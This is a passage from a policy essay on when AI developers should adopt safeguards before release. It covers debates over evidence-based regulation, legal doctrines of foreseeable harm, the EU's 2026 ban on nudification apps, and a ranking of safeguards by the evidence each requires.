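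The case against requiring safeguards before release has some merit. The alarm over GPT-2 and repeated warnings about elections show that experts can be confidently wrong about misuse, and a bad restriction may stay in place after the fear that led to it has passed.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and the industry pays for much of the research. They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. That comparison is also an argument from precedent, and it is imperfect because the tobacco companies were casting doubt on a harm that was already killing people, whereas many disputes about AI concern harms that haven't occurred. Bommasani and colleagues also cite tobacco and oil, but say they aren't suggesting that AI companies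 have the same motives.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks, keep records or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation, because those rules will produce the missing evidence.

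The decision rule supports the paper's argument, since even a low probability of harm (p) justifies safeguards that impose little burden (c). But the paper slightly understates the burden of extra paperwork when it calls it practically negligible. Most of its 15 objectives involve documents, and a start-up with ten employees would notice the extra work more than Google would.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Rishi Bommasani was the first author of an article that Casper and colleagues criticise for asking that strict policies meet a high standard of evidence. He was also a lead writer of the California report, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto. The report recommends judging AI by its marginal risk, but it also counts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence. It supports incident reporting, outside evaluations and protection for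 whistleblowers, all of which Casper and colleagues want. The two sides still disagree, mainly about restrictions on the models themselves.

### Foreseeable harm in law

Courts and legislatures were deciding what businesses should have foreseen long before AI existed. The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that sort job applications, must assess the risks of this misuse as well as those of intended use.

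This definition doesn't specify what makes behaviour foreseeable, but a well-known precedent is obvious evidence that it was. A company would struggle to convince a regulator that it couldn't have foreseen something newspapers had reported for years. However, the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary image generator usually isn't a high-risk system.

American courts often consider similar past incidents, particularly when somebody sues a business over a crime on its premises. In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), California's Supreme Court refused to make such incidents a strict requirement, partly because the first victim would then always lose. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), it held that a shopping centre had to hire security guards only if violent crime was highly foreseeable, which a victim could rarely prove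 without similar earlier crimes there. Courts could require cheaper precautions when crime was less foreseeable. This resembles the decision rule, in which a higher c requires a higher p.

In product defect cases, American courts generally admit earlier accidents as evidence of danger only if they were substantially similar to the one in dispute. Somebody suing the maker of a video generator could cite the abuse of image generators, and the two sides would then argue about whether the similarities were related to the harm. Courts have not settled how far these principles apply to AI developers, especially when a user deliberately commits a crime.

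Liability can also discourage companies from writing forecasts down. Casper and colleagues note that companies sometimes lose in court because internal documents show they knew of a danger, as in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), which concerned the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Lawyers therefore warn employees to be careful about what they put in emails. If a developer's staff predict a misuse and managers ignore them, the company may be safer in court without a record of the prediction. Casper and colleagues would require the documents and let courts compare them with those of rival developers, so that companies no longer benefit from leaving risks unrecorded.

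Sometimes an old law already covers a new technology. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls using a clone of Joe Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The analogy is strong because a machine lets one caller disturb thousands of people whether it plays a tape or generates the speech.

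The ruling took little effort and no forecasting, but it does little before release because it applies to callers and doesn't require the makers of voice cloners to add safeguards. When the commission fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million, it relied on a different law, which prohibits falsifying the caller's number. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided that trial judges don't have to follow the commission's reading of the 1991 act.

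### The European ban on nudification

The EU has gone further and turned a precedent into a condition of release. Its laws had dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules, which left what Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs in charge of the bill, called a "lacuna" (Euronews, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the EU's law on online platforms could cover Grok because it was part of X, but not stand-alone nudification apps. Later remedies were therefore unavailable for some of the worst products, and Anderljung and Hazell give the lack of such remedies as one condition for restricting the product itself.

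The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for its position on the bill, including a ban on nudifier apps, according to heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*. The article describes Grok as a direct target. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make CSAM, or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. It also bars a system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A regulator can therefore act against a new product before it has any victims. The lawmakers justified the ban by citing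 the widespread use of earlier systems for this abuse.

These two categories fit the decision rule well. A nudification app has almost no legitimate use, so society loses very little by banning it. A general image generator has many legitimate uses, so its provider can sell it as long as it has good enough safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, filtering requests and results, and detecting repeated abuse.

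The ban covers audio as well as images and video, although the precedent for audio is weak because people have rarely used voice cloning for sexual abuse. But c is small too, because hardly any honest business needs to imitate a real person in a sexual scene without consent.

Parliament adopted the ban partly because of Grok, but the ban would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok's users made of strangers. It covers sexual acts and exposed intimate parts, but not partial nudity that leaves those parts covered.

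It is also unclear how the ban will affect open-weight models. The ban covers foreseeable abuse only if it is possible without "significant technical modification". Anderljung and Hazell note that users could turn off Stable Diffusion's early safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, which does not seem significant. Fine-tuning a model on pornography takes more work, and regulators or courts will have to decide whether it counts as significant.

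Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined no more than €140,000, which might not deter it, though regulators could also force it off the European market. The ban is only days old, so nobody yet knows whether it reduces the abuse.

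### Safeguards ranked by the evidence they need

The more a safeguard costs honest users, the better the evidence for it should be. Here is a rough ranking, starting with the safeguards that need the least:

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Paperwork | Uncertainty about what harms will occur |
| Marks and labels on AI output | Some technical work | Signs that people may mistake the output for real |
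| Testing for a particular misuse | Staff time and a short delay | A plausible way for the harm to happen |
| Consent checks for faces and voices | Inconvenience, and exclusion of people who can't complete them | One earlier modality in which the same features led to abuse |
| Filters on requests and results | Wrongly refused requests | A close precedent, and measured error rates |
| Staged release | Months of delay for most users | A close precedent, and reason to think early users will reveal the problem |
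| Withholding the model or its weights | Most or all of the benefits | Severe harm, no workable later fix, and few substitutes |

Incident reporting comes first because it doesn't depend on predicting the right harm. A company that has to report serious incidents will report a deleted database as well as a fraud, so reporting also catches failures that nobody intended, which a search for misuse would miss. Bommasani and colleagues add that the reports may reveal dangers that existing regulators already have the power to address.

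The EU already requires labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the marks. Modest evidence was enough to justify these rules, though labels do little for the victims of sexual deepfakes.

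Justifying a consent check requires a closer precedent, but little else. People had misused others' faces and voices without permission for years before OpenAI built a consent check into Sora 2, and the check did not affect most other uses of the video generator. If a check would exclude people with a good reason to use the product, such as a patient who can no longer speak, the company can make exceptions instead of dropping the check.

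A precedent alone will rarely justify withholding a model. It can show that a harm is likely, but the developer also needs to know that rivals don't offer the same thing and that no less restrictive measure would work. OpenAI had good reason to expect that people would use Voice Engine for fraud, but much less reason to think that withholding it would prevent fraud. The case for withholding is stronger for a program like MegaSyn, if the potential harm is mass poisoning. Even then, Anderljung and Hazell prefer access through the developer's own servers, with a filter for toxic results and an approval process for researchers who need them.

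Releasing a model's weights calls for more caution than opening a hosted service, because the developer can't take them back. A developer who is unsure about p can first run the model on its own servers for six months, see what people try to do with it, and then publish the weights.
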